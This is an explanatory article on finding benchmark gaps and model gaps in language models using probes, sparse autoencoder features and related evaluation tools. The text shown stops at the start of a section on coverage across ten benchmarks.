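# Benchmark gaps and model gaps: what AI evaluations leave untested and what models represent but cannot use

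## What do benchmark scores and internal representations each show?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting how a passage continues. Developers judge these models mostly by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers can also estimate which concepts a model represents from the numbers it computes while processing text. The two kinds of evidence can conflict. A benchmark gap is a concept that a model represents but that a benchmark, or a set of benchmarks, tests little or not at all. A model gap is a concept that a model represents at least in part but handles badly when tested. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) paired the two terms and proposed a way to search for both, called Competency Gaps, which attributes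 benchmark results to features inside the model.

### Benchmarks and their averages

A benchmark consists of inputs, reference answers and a scoring function. One input with its reference answer is called an item. Suppose an item's input is "Mia had 12 apples and gave away 5. How many are left?" and its reference answer is 7. The scoring function gives one point if the model's final answer is 7 and zero otherwise. The benchmark score is the share of items that earn the point. Checking whether an answer matches the reference in this way is called exact match, and it is the usual practice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact match, alone or with other metrics.

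An average over items does not reveal where the errors fall. Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, gave GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, the problems of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Each prompt contained a few solved problems as examples, and the researchers varied how they chose them. They took complex problems, or problems from the same topic as the question, or problems that call for the same narrower skill. GPT-4 solved these percentages of the test problems:

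| Topic | Complex examples | Same-topic examples | Same-skill examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prealgebra | 71.6 | 71.2 | 74.3 |
| Algebra | 70.8 | 67.9 | 73.1 |
| Probability | 53.1 | 54.6 | 58.0 |
| Number theory | 49.6 | 47.0 | 51.1 |
| Geometry | 36.5 | 39.5 | 41.8 |
| Precalculus | 26.7 | 31.1 | 33.7 |
| Intermediate algebra | 23.4 | 24.1 | 27.0 |
| All problems | 50.3 | 50.3 | 53.9 |

The model's best overall score on MATH was 53.9%, but it solved only roughly a quarter of the intermediate algebra problems. Complex examples and same-topic examples produced the same overall score, 50.3%, though their precalculus scores differed by more than four points. Topic scores are also coarse averages, so they can hide a weak skill. When Didolkar and colleagues had GPT-4 name the skill behind each of the 7,500 training problems, it produced about 5,000 names, which it then merged into 117 broader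 skills.

People usually take a score on grade-school word problems as evidence of a wider ability, such as multi-step mathematical reasoning. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people claim it measures. A benchmark can have low construct validity because its items don't represent the full range of possible items. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions reused from AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates sit without a calculator. The examiners picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Construct validity can also be low because an item requires something besides the target ability. If the scoring function for the apple problem accepts only the digit, a model that subtracts correctly but replies "seven" scores zero.

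### Performance, capability and elicitation

Linguists and psychologists have long allowed that a creature may know more than its behaviour reveals. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge that underlies a skill, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the difference with a native English speaker who mistakenly says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows how to conjugate the verb, but a passing limit of attention or memory caused the error. A monolingual English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin, however, lacks the knowledge itself.

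The distinction is useful because it leads to experiments. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows, which they could watch without using their hands, the infants looked longer at objects that floated without support, as though surprised. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a deficit. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might only reflect the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which is stronger evidence of a deficit because signing does not depend on the vocal tract.

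Firestone argues for the same care in comparing people with machines, and draws most of his cases from image classifiers. Some of these networks confidently label a pattern of visual noise "crossword puzzle", but they must choose from a fixed list of labels. Under the same restriction, people tended to pick the network's label more often than chance would predict, so the mistake does not prove that the networks process images in an alien way. In another case, researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. Restricted answers do not explain this failure, because people choose between the same two answers and find the task trivial. These were image networks from some years ago, so the result is little evidence about present language models, but the same procedure applies to them. Before attributing a failure to missing knowledge,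 one removes the obstacles that could have caused it.

Research on language models uses slightly different terms. Performance is what a model scores under given test conditions. Capability is what it can do under some reasonable set of conditions, only a few of which any test samples. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a capability through prompting, more thinking time, tools or further training. The MATH experiment is a small example of elicitation. GPT-4 solved 42.2% of the problems with a standard prompt that contained a fixed set of worked examples, and 53.9% with examples matched to the skill. Nobody retrained the model between the two measurements, so the lower score understated what it could do, and there is no particular reason to think the higher score is its limit. Better prompting did not remove the weak spots, though, as intermediate algebra had the lowest score under all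 three ways of choosing examples.

Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure. If a model solves a fair sample of new problems, it has the capability, unless it was lucky or the answers had leaked. Failure shows only that the model did not solve the problems under the conditions tested, and someone may later find conditions under which it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes this as a general limit of behavioural tests, which can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent.

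Capability in this sense still describes behaviour, so it is narrower than Chomsky's competence. A model might contain information that no reasonable prompt brings into an answer, and researchers have to examine the model's internal states to find it.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the numbers that the model computes on the way are its activations. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

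$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. The attention step, Attn, brings in information from other tokens in the text. The step labelled MLP, for multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each token separately.

In the sentence "Mia had 12 apples and gave away 5," the vector at the token "5" at first describes little more than a numeral. Some layers later, after attention has brought in information from the earlier words, it may also encode that the five are apples and that Mia no longer has them. The concept "taken away" may be spread across many numbers in the vector. Individual neurons also often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers look for patterns across the whole vector.

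A probe is a small classifier that they train to read one chosen property from the activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the tool its name and stressed that training the probe leaves the network itself unchanged. Suppose that the property is whether a sentence calls for subtraction. The researcher collects a few thousand sentences, labels each one "subtraction" or "other", runs them all through the model, and saves the activation vector $h$ from one layer at the last token. The probe then learns a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

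$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes out close to 1 for the subtraction sentences and close to 0 for the rest. For the sentence about Mia a good probe might return 0.93. The final step is to score the probe on sentences that it did not see in training, since a classifier with thousands of weights can easily fit its own training set. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a real experiment along these lines. Its authors trained one probe per layer to recover the arithmetic operation in each step of a worked solution to a grade-school problem, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for the test.

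Researchers report a probe's success as accuracy or as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true cases the probe catches against the share of false cases it wrongly flags, as one lowers the threshold for saying yes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. If three subtraction sentences score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two other sentences score 0.6 and 0.2, the subtraction sentence scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC is useful when one class is rare. If only a tenth of the sentences involve subtraction, a probe that gives every sentence the same low score is 90% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

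A probe can perform poorly even when the model contains the information it is looking for, because the result depends a good deal on how researchers define the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a small model trained only on move records from Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Probes trained to tell black discs from white ones reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy at one of the middle layers rose to 99%.

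### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the researcher has to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no such decision. It is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on a large collection of activation vectors from one layer of the model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the standard form:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

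The encoder, on the left, turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of values $z$. The function $\sigma$ sets many of those values to zero. The decoder, on the right, approximately rebuilds the original vector from $z$. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt vector and too many non-zero entries in $z$. The SAE therefore learns to describe each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is called a feature, and the full set is called the dictionary. The dictionary that Bohacek and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has about 65,000 features, and the one for Google's smaller Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000.

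At the token "5" in the sentence about Mia, perhaps fifty features would be active and the other tens of thousands would be zero. Each feature starts as a number without a description. To label it, researchers gather the passages where it is most strongly active and have a language model briefly describe what they share. A real label from the Llama dictionary is "Mathematical addition operator in calculations". One way to check a label is to test how well a second language model can use it alone to predict where else the feature will be active. The label is still a guess, and researchers dispute how closely the features themselves match the concepts a model works with. SAEs are useful for finding gaps because each one gives researchers a fixed list of candidate concepts to compare with any number of benchmarks.

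### Two senses of "represents"

Writers use "represents" for two different claims. The weaker claim is that the information can be decoded from the model's activations. The stronger claim is that the model uses the information to compute its answer. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how language models add numbers, explicitly uses the weaker sense. It credits the model with a clear and stable representation of something, such as a carried digit, at a given layer once a probe there is at or near 100% accurate on new examples.

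A probe alone can show that information is available in a model's activations, but not whether that information has any causal role. The probe is the researcher's classifier, not part of the model, and the model's later layers may not use the pattern it detects. For example, a probe might read "subtraction" almost perfectly from the activations at "5" while the model adds the two numbers and answers 17. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this limit of probing as well established among researchers.

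To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers alter its activations and check how the output changes. In the apple problem, one could remove the direction that the probe found and see whether the answer changes from 7 while the model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same. In the best-known intervention, which Lee and colleagues recount, researchers at Anthropic found an SAE feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased the feature's value, the model's text turned towards the bridge. This shows that the feature can change what the model writes. To test whether the model relies on it when answering an ordinary question about San Francisco, researchers would need to remove the feature and check whether the answer gets worse.

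The word "feature" is ambiguous in the same way. Barez and colleagues use it only for a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour connected with it. The thousands of directions an SAE produces are also called features, before anyone has tested whether they affect behaviour.

Even a feature that passes the causal test doesn't prove that the model has a skill. If a feature labelled "subtraction" is active on the apple problem, that is a reason to count the problem as one that involves subtraction. Judging whether the model can subtract requires the scoring function. Bohacek and colleagues separate the two in their method, using activations to decide which concepts an item involves and the benchmark's own scores to judge how well the model did.

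## What are benchmark gaps and model gaps, and how are they found?

Bohacek and colleagues define "benchmark gap" and "model gap" each in two ways, by measurement and by what the model represents. The definitions overlap, but those based on measurement are broader, which affects what one may conclude from a gap.

### Two definitions of each gap

In their abstract, Bohacek and colleagues call model gaps "particular sub-areas where the models are weak" and benchmark gaps "imbalanced coverage in the benchmarks themselves". Researchers can find both without looking inside the model. In the same way, a teacher can notice that a class does badly on fractions (a weak sub-area) or that an exam has ten questions on algebra and none on geometry (imbalanced coverage).

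When discussing the limits of their method, the same researchers restrict both terms to concepts the model represents. A benchmark gap is then a represented concept that the evaluations do not adequately test, and a model gap is one whose representation is too flawed or partial for the model to apply it effectively to tasks. They use this narrower reading because their method searches the features of an SAE, so it can only find concepts that have some representation in the model.

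The measurement definitions therefore include cases that the representation definitions leave out. Coverage can be imbalanced because a benchmark has too much of something, such as when half of its reading passages are about football, even though the benchmark tests football and the model may represent it well. A sub-area can also be weak because the model has no representation of it. A model trained only on English text would fail questions in Basque, and an SAE trained on its activations would have no feature for Basque grammar. This is a model gap only by the measurement definition.

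The representation definition of a model gap also combines two faults. The information inside the model may be incomplete or wrong (a partial representation), or it may be present but not used in the answer (an unapplied representation). Read strictly, the researchers' wording covers only flawed representations that the model also cannot apply. There seems little reason to exclude a sound representation that the model fails to use, so the table below counts both faults as model gaps.

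| Does the model represent the concept? | Does the benchmark test it? | Result | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Poor, if tested | Absent concept |
| Yes, at least in part | Little or not at all | No informative score | Benchmark gap |
| Only in part, or wrongly | Yes | Poor | Model gap (partial representation) |
| Yes, but the information does not reach the answer | Yes | Poor | Model gap (unapplied representation) |
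| Yes | Yes | Good | No gap |

For example, a benchmark of grade-school sums that never mentions two cities does not test the concept of time differences between cities, so that concept is a benchmark gap for any model that represents it. Someone could add a hundred questions such as "It is noon in London in January. What time is it in Tokyo?" Two models could then get the same low score on these questions for different reasons. One might have a partial representation, encoding that the two cities keep different times but not which is ahead. The other might have an unapplied representation, encoding the nine-hour difference in its middle layers, where a probe can read it, but still answering "noon".

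The example also shows that a gap depends on both the model and the benchmark. Time differences may be a benchmark gap in one set of questions but well covered in another. Adding questions about them closes the benchmark gap, and the model's answers may then reveal a model gap.

The pairing of the terms is new, but researchers have looked for weak sub-areas for some time. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) traces the work on "slice finding", the automatic search for groups of data on which a model underperforms. Early methods divided the data by metadata, such as the source of a text, so they depended on someone having recorded the relevant category. Later methods grouped items by learned representations, vectors that are close together for similar items, and looked for groups with many errors. Most of that work concerned image classifiers and narrow language tasks, such as judging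 whether a review is positive. Other tools let developers test a language system on a precise hypothesis, for example that it mishandles negation, but the developers had to think of the hypothesis first. Bohacek and colleagues adopt slice finding's aim of discovering weak areas without naming them in advance, and also search for what the benchmark omits.

### From activations to scores

The procedure needs a model, an SAE for one of its layers, and at least one benchmark on which the model's answers already have scores. The SAE's dictionary contains $K$ features, and Bohacek and colleagues treat each feature as a concept. They run the text of every item through the model and record how active each concept is at every token. If item $i$ has $n_i$ tokens, and $\mathrm{SAE}(x_{i,j}, c)$ is the activation of concept $c$ at token $j$, the item's activation for that concept is the average

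$$a_i(c) = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \mathrm{SAE}(x_{i,j}, c).$$

The value is zero if the concept is active nowhere in the item and positive otherwise. Averaging keeps items from counting more because of their length, but it also dilutes concepts that appear only briefly. A feature with a value of 4 on one token and zero on the rest averages 0.2 over an item of 20 tokens, but only 0.02 over an item of 200.

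Coverage compares the concept's total activation in a benchmark $b$ with that of the average concept in the dictionary:

$$\chi_{\mathrm{bench}}(b,c) = \frac{\sum_i a_i(c)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_i a_i(c')}.$$

A coverage of 1 means the benchmark activates the concept as much as the average concept, and a coverage of 0 means the benchmark never activates it. The measure is relative, so a concept's coverage can fall because other concepts became more active. It also depends on the scale of each feature. A feature that typically takes larger values than another gets higher coverage from the same number of relevant items.

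Performance is an average of the item scores, in which items count in proportion to how strongly they activate the concept. With $s_i$ for the score of item $i$,

$$\chi_{\mathrm{model}}(b,c) = \frac{\sum_i a_i(c)\, s_i}{\sum_i a_i(c)}.$$

For items marked right or wrong, the result lies between 0 and 1. If the concept is not active anywhere in the benchmark, the denominator is zero and performance is undefined.

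Bohacek and colleagues also combine the values from separate benchmarks to give each concept one coverage score, $X_{\mathrm{bench}}$, and one performance score, $X_{\mathrm{model}}$, for a whole suite. They can do this because all the benchmarks share the same dictionary, whereas topic labels written by different designers for different benchmarks would not match. A benchmark that never activates a concept has no performance value for it, so a concept's performance score for the suite may rest on only a few benchmarks.

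The researchers use cutoffs to identify gaps from the scores. They count a concept as missing if its coverage is below $e^{-5}$ (about 0.0067), which is less than one percent of the average concept's coverage. They call concepts in the lowest tenth underrepresented and those in the highest tenth overrepresented. Because these tenths are relative, every benchmark has underrepresented concepts, however well its designers chose the items, though it could in principle have no missing ones. With a dictionary of 65,000 features, the lowest tenth contains 6,500 concepts.

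A benchmark can omit a concept without being flawed, because the concept may be irrelevant to what the benchmark is meant to test. The researchers therefore give Google's Gemini language model the list of missing concepts and a definition of the benchmark, and ask it which concepts are essential. They separately had Gemini mark each concept as relevant or irrelevant to each benchmark. It marked 34.5% of the labelled Llama concepts as relevant to Vectara, which tests whether summaries stay faithful to their source, but only 4.9% as relevant to WinoGrande, which tests whom or what an ambiguous word refers to. The claim that a benchmark should have tested a concept therefore depends on how Gemini interprets short labels written by other language models.

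Because the labels can mislead, the researchers built a web application that shows the items behind each score. For example, Llama 3.1 8B processes only text, yet one of its features has a label about adjusting the contrast of images. The researchers looked at the passages that activated this feature and found metadata, Photoshop scripts and image-editing tutorials.

### Four items and three concepts

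An invented benchmark with four items shows how the scores work. The model answers the first two items correctly. The dictionary has three concepts: addition (A), time of day (T), and refusing a request (R).

| Item | Score | Activation of A | Activation of T | Activation of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
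| Total | | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The average of the three totals is 1.0. Dividing each total by this average gives a coverage of 2 for A, 1 for T and 0 for R. The performance values are

$$\chi_{\mathrm{model}}(A) = \frac{0.8\cdot 1 + 0.6\cdot 1 + 0.2\cdot 0 + 0.4\cdot 0}{2.0} = 0.70,$$

$$\chi_{\mathrm{model}}(T) = \frac{0\cdot 1 + 0.2\cdot 1 + 0.6\cdot 0 + 0.2\cdot 0}{1.0} = 0.20,$$

while R would require dividing zero by zero and has no value.

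R is a benchmark gap if this benchmark ought to test refusals. The concept is in the dictionary because it was active on some of the SAE's training text, which is a reason to think the model represents it, but none of the four items tests how well the model refuses.

T is a candidate for a model gap. The model's ordinary score is 50%, but its performance on T is 0.20, the lower of the two defined values. Whether T counts as a gap depends on the cutoff. Taken literally, the threshold of 0.0067 would also apply to performance, and 0.20 is about thirty times higher. A concept would fall below that threshold only if more than 99% of its activation were on items the model got wrong. Bohacek and colleagues mostly discuss model gaps by listing the concepts with the poorest performance, and T would be on such a list.

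The value for T depends heavily on item 3, which holds 60% of the concept's total activation. If the model had answered that item correctly, performance on T would have been 0.80 instead of 0.20. Performance on A would also have risen to 0.80, because item 3 activates A a little, so T would no longer have stood out as the weaker concept. Real benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of items, but many concepts are active on very few of them. For three of their models, the researchers restricted the lists of best and worst concepts to those active in at least five benchmarks and on at least 50 items, which makes it less likely that a single item decides a concept's score.

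Coverage can change even when the relevant items do not. If all the activations of A doubled, the average total would rise from 1 to 5/3 and the coverage of T would drop from 1 to 0.6, though the benchmark would still mention the time of day just as often. A low coverage score therefore isn't enough to conclude that a benchmark neglects a subject; the items need to be checked too.

### Models and benchmarks

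The researchers applied the method to five open models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Other groups had already released all the features they used. The Llama features came from layer 19 and the Gemma features from layer 20. For Qwen, they used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to imitate one of the model's own steps instead of rebuilding their input.

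Reusing features takes little computation. A single SAE adds roughly as much as one extra layer of the model, typically a few percent for a model with 8 billion parameters. Reuse also makes the quality of the results depend on the quality of other people's labels. Many labels for the Mistral features are fragments of a few words, and only some of the Qwen features have labels.

The main suite has ten benchmarks. Natural Questions and Vectara test factual accuracy, while GSM8K and MATH test grade-school and competition mathematics, respectively. AGIEval, LogicBench, SocialIQA and WinoGrande test various kinds of reasoning, and BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias. The researchers also analysed Llama's results on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same request. They scored each item 1 if Llama won and 0 if it lost, and read activations from both the request and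 the answer, since both affect which model people prefer. With Qwen, they analysed five further benchmarks, including two that test programming and computer use.

All five models are small, and the oldest dates from 2023. In the researchers' own runs on MATH, Gemma solved 5.3% of the problems and Mistral 7.7%. Concepts that these models handle badly may not be difficult for the strongest current models. The coverage results depend less on the model because they describe the benchmark items, although a different model would supply a different list of concepts.

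### How stable are the scores?

Bohacek and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on particular items by repeating the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the items from each benchmark. For Llama, the standard deviation was 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage; for Gemma, it was 0.012 for performance and 0.011 for coverage. The scores therefore don't depend heavily on a few questions, at least for a typical concept.

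But any two of these runs share most of their items, so the test understates how much the scores would change with newly written questions. For a simple average, dropping a random fifth of the items gives half the standard deviation of drawing a new sample of the full size. Doubling the figures is a rough correction, and the performance scores would still be fairly stable. The coverage figure is more worrying when it is used to identify missing concepts, because at 0.025 it is nearly four times the cutoff below which a concept counts as missing. Rare concepts probably vary less than typical ones, but those close to the cutoff could still change category with a different selection of items.

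In a second test, the researchers deleted the 100 items most strongly associated with Llama's 100 best-performing concepts, and the median performance across concepts fell by 0.6% on average. Deleting the 100 items most associated with the worst-performing concepts raised it by 1.3%. The researchers take this as a sign that the scores capture something meaningful about the concepts, but the evidence is weak because the formula almost guarantees the result. A concept performs badly when its activation is concentrated on items the model got wrong, so deleting those items mostly deletes errors, and the average rises whether or not the concept caused them.

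The most interesting test kept Llama's scores but took the concepts and activations from Gemma, a different model whose SAE has a smaller dictionary. The distributions of scores had a similar shape, and some of the themes matched. Legal concepts were among the best performers with both sets of features (legal reasoning in multiple-choice questions for Llama, references to legal cases for Gemma). Discussions of factual accuracy had some of the lowest coverage in Llama's dictionary, as did terms related to correctness in Gemma's.

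This agreement is only at the level of themes. The researchers chose the matching pairs by hand and give no figure for how often concepts in the two dictionaries agree. With so many labels, some plausible pairs would probably turn up even if the rankings had little in common. The test makes it unlikely that the main themes are accidents of one SAE, but it does not show that a particular concept would keep its rank with a different SAE.

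### Finding weaknesses without reading activations

Several other methods look for weaknesses using only a model's inputs and outputs. EvalTree, which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2025, starts from the items of one benchmark. A language model describes the capability each item requires, and another model turns the descriptions into embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together when the texts are similar. An algorithm then groups the embeddings into nested clusters, forming a tree with broad skills near the top and narrow ones further down. EvalTree calculates the tested model's accuracy in each branch, with a margin of error, and reports the branches where even the upper end of the margin is below a chosen threshold.

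Bohacek and colleagues ran EvalTree on MATH with their five models:

| Model | MATH accuracy | Weaknesses reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.3% | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.7% | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9% | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 71 |
| DeepSeek's version of Llama | 47.1% | 57 |

Gemma had by far the lowest accuracy and the fewest reported weaknesses, probably because a model that fails almost everywhere has few separate weak areas. The number of gaps is therefore a poor measure of how weak a model is. EvalTree's descriptions also differ in kind from SAE labels. For the DeepSeek model, one weakness EvalTree found was using Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients, whereas one of the worst-performing SAE concepts was "multi-digit numbers". A developer could write new exercises directly from EvalTree's description. The SAE label is harder to act on,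 but a developer can track the same feature across benchmarks, while EvalTree builds a new tree for each one.

AutoDetect, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2024, writes its own questions instead of taking them from an existing benchmark. One language model, the examiner, breaks a task such as coding or mathematics into specific points to test. A second writes questions on each point and adapts them to where the tested model struggles, and a third marks the answers. AutoDetect's taxonomy has 116 categories. Because its questions are new, it can test a concept that no benchmark contains, whereas Competency Gaps can only identify the concept as untested, and somebody then has to write the questions. A third tool, garak, uses fixed sets of prompts to look for safety and security failures, such as answering a harmful request or repeating a word endlessly.

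Bohacek and colleagues compared their results with those of AutoDetect and garak. They asked a language model to match each of those tools' categories to SAE concepts, then checked whether the matched concepts included model gaps. For Llama, their method recovered all three of garak's gaps and 42 of AutoDetect's 43. For Gemma, it recovered all nine of garak's and all 43 of AutoDetect's. It also found additional gaps within the same categories, which they present as an advantage over the other tools.

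The complete figures make the recovery rates much less impressive, because a method that reports a gap in every category will always recover the gaps that another method finds, and Competency Gaps reported gaps in nearly every category. For Gemma, it found gaps in all 116 AutoDetect categories, while AutoDetect found them in 43. For Llama, it found gaps in 115, missing one category where AutoDetect had found a weakness. In the comparison with garak, it found gaps in nine of 11 categories for Llama and in all 11 for Gemma.

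Such results can be explained by the large number of gaps counted. The researchers counted more than 10,000 model gaps in Gemma outside garak's categories alone, and Gemma's dictionary has about 16,000 features. If over 60% of all features are gaps, five features picked at random have about a 99% chance of including at least one. The lowest tenth of the dictionary would contain only about 1,600 features, so the researchers must have counted gaps far more broadly here than they would have by ranking features in tenths. Some of the extra gaps may well be real weaknesses that the other tools missed, but the comparison cannot show this because it includes no categories in which the model is known to be strong and the method should have found nothing.

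Coverage seems to measure what a benchmark's items are about better than it measures which skills they require. Arena-Hard-Auto, a system for building difficult benchmarks, uses a language model to judge whether each item calls for certain qualities, including problem-solving and creativity. On GSM8K, the judge found that 99% of items required problem-solving and none required creativity. Yet the SAE concepts that a language model had matched to creativity had an average coverage of 0.06, twice that of the concepts matched to problem-solving. On BBQ, the judge found that 78% of items required problem-solving and 1% required creativity, but average coverage was 0.02 for the problem-solving concepts and 0.22 for the creativity concepts. An item can require a skill without containing any text about it, and a feature whose label mentions creativity may respond to the word or to a style of writing.

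### What the model's own features add

Bohacek and colleagues give several reasons for working with the tested model's features. Evaluators don't have to guess beforehand which weaknesses to look for. The same list of concepts works for every benchmark, and it has at least 16,000 entries, while the other tools have between a few and several hundred categories. The evaluation is also grounded in the model's internal representations.

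All but the last of these advantages are available without the tested model's activations. Tjuatja and Neubig demonstrated this with a method for finding the kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. For each word in a large collection of texts, they took a vector of 768 numbers from Longformer, a separate model that encodes the word and its context, and appended the two probabilities that the compared models gave to the word. An SAE might have ignored two numbers among 770, so they scaled up the probabilities until they made up 70% of the vector's magnitude. They then trained an SAE with 3,000 features on these vectors, kept only the features associated with a clear difference between the two models, and had a language model label them.

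The features that remained were very specific. Larger models were better at predicting archaic spellings and dialect, and models trained for conversation were better at certain kinds of dialogue. Tjuatja and Neubig's method also found differences between models with nearly equal perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text on average. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had perplexities of 9.86 and 9.80, but they differed in how well they predicted particular formats and sentence structures.

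Here the concepts come from Longformer and describe the text, so the method can reveal a weakness in something that the tested models do not represent at all, which Competency Gaps cannot do. However, it cannot show whether a weak model lacks the concept or has it and fails to use it. Text embeddings can therefore be used to find a wider range of weak areas, but claiming a gap under the representation definition requires evidence from the model itself, such as its own features.

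The test with Gemma's features suggests that developers can apply the method to a model for which nobody has trained an SAE. But if Gemma's features are active on an item, that shows at most that Gemma represents the concept. Developers would have to assume that Llama does too, and the analysis becomes a kind of slice finding that uses another model's features. The more interchangeable the dictionaries are, the less the results depend on what the tested model represents.

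*Less is Enough* (2026), a paper on generating varied training data, gives a mathematical argument for SAE features. It compares two ways of checking which features a set of texts covers. The first reads the SAE features directly. The second groups texts into clusters by their embeddings, assigns each feature to a cluster, and uses the clusters to estimate whether the features are covered. The paper proves that the SAE measure is exact and that the cluster measure is an approximation that can be wrong about individual features. The proof is sound but shows little, because the paper defines coverage in terms of SAE features. If it had defined coverage by clusters, the SAE measure would have been the approximation. Experiments are needed to determine which measure better matches the concepts people care about.

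The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, provide some experimental evidence. The team, which develops the Qwen models at Alibaba, also reads the contents of benchmarks from SAE features, but more simply than Bohacek and colleagues. It looks only at the last token of each item and notes which features are active there, ignoring how strongly. The set of all features that appear in at least one item is the benchmark's footprint, $F(D)$. The share of benchmark $D_1$ that another benchmark $D_2$ covers is then

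$$\mathrm{overlap}(D_1, D_2) = \frac{|F(D_1)\cap F(D_2)|}{|F(D_1)|}.$$

MATH covers 63% of the features of GSM8K, but GSM8K covers only 10% of the features of MATH. We would expect this if competition problems include most of what appears in grade-school problems and much more.

The team then tested whether footprints predict how models score. Using 26 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), it measured how closely scores on one benchmark followed scores on another, for all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks. Pairs whose features overlapped more tended to have scores that followed each other more closely, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of the similarity between scores arises because longer training improves results on every benchmark. When the team controlled for this, using scores on the broad knowledge test MMLU as a measure of general ability, the correlation rose to 0.76.

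A further experiment concerned redundancy. *Qwen-Scope* gives the example of two percentage problems, one about spools of thread and one about socks, which have the same mathematical structure. If a benchmark contains many such pairs, a small random sample of its items should rank models in nearly the same order as the whole. The team measured how quickly the ranking settles as the sample grows. It then estimated redundancy from features alone, with no scores, as

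$$\hat{R}(D) = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n}{|F(D)|},$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $c_n$ is the average share of the footprint that $n$ random items reach. The estimate is high when a few items already activate most of the benchmark's features and when the benchmark has few features for its size. If two benchmarks of equal size approach their full footprints at the same rate, but one has 1,000 features and the other 2,000, the smaller footprint counts as twice as redundant. Across 17 benchmarks, the rank correlation between the estimate and the redundancy measured from scores was about 0.85.

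Part of that correlation may come from the size of the benchmarks, since both measures tend to rise with the number of items. But the team notes that GSM8K, with 1,319 items, is more redundant than MMLU-Redux, with 3,000, and that SuperGPQA has fairly low redundancy despite having over 26,000. All of the checkpoints also came from pre-training, so the results might differ for finished models from several developers. The two experiments support using features in bulk, because whole footprints carry real information about which benchmarks resemble each other. This is compatible with the odd results for problem-solving and creativity, which depended on the labels of only a few dozen features.

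*Qwen-Scope* suggests that a suite containing MATH can drop GSM8K and still rank models almost equally well, because MATH covers 63% of GSM8K's features. For finding gaps, however, the other 37% matters more. Some of those features probably reflect only the everyday settings of the word problems, such as socks and thread, but any that reflect a skill would become benchmark gaps if GSM8K were dropped, unless another benchmark in the suite covered them.

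## What do current benchmarks leave untested?

Bohacek and colleagues measured how much of the Llama 3.1 8B concept dictionary their ten main benchmarks cover. Together the benchmarks activate almost every concept, but coverage is very uneven, and nine of the ten each leave out at least 30% of the dictionary.

### Coverage across ten benchmarks

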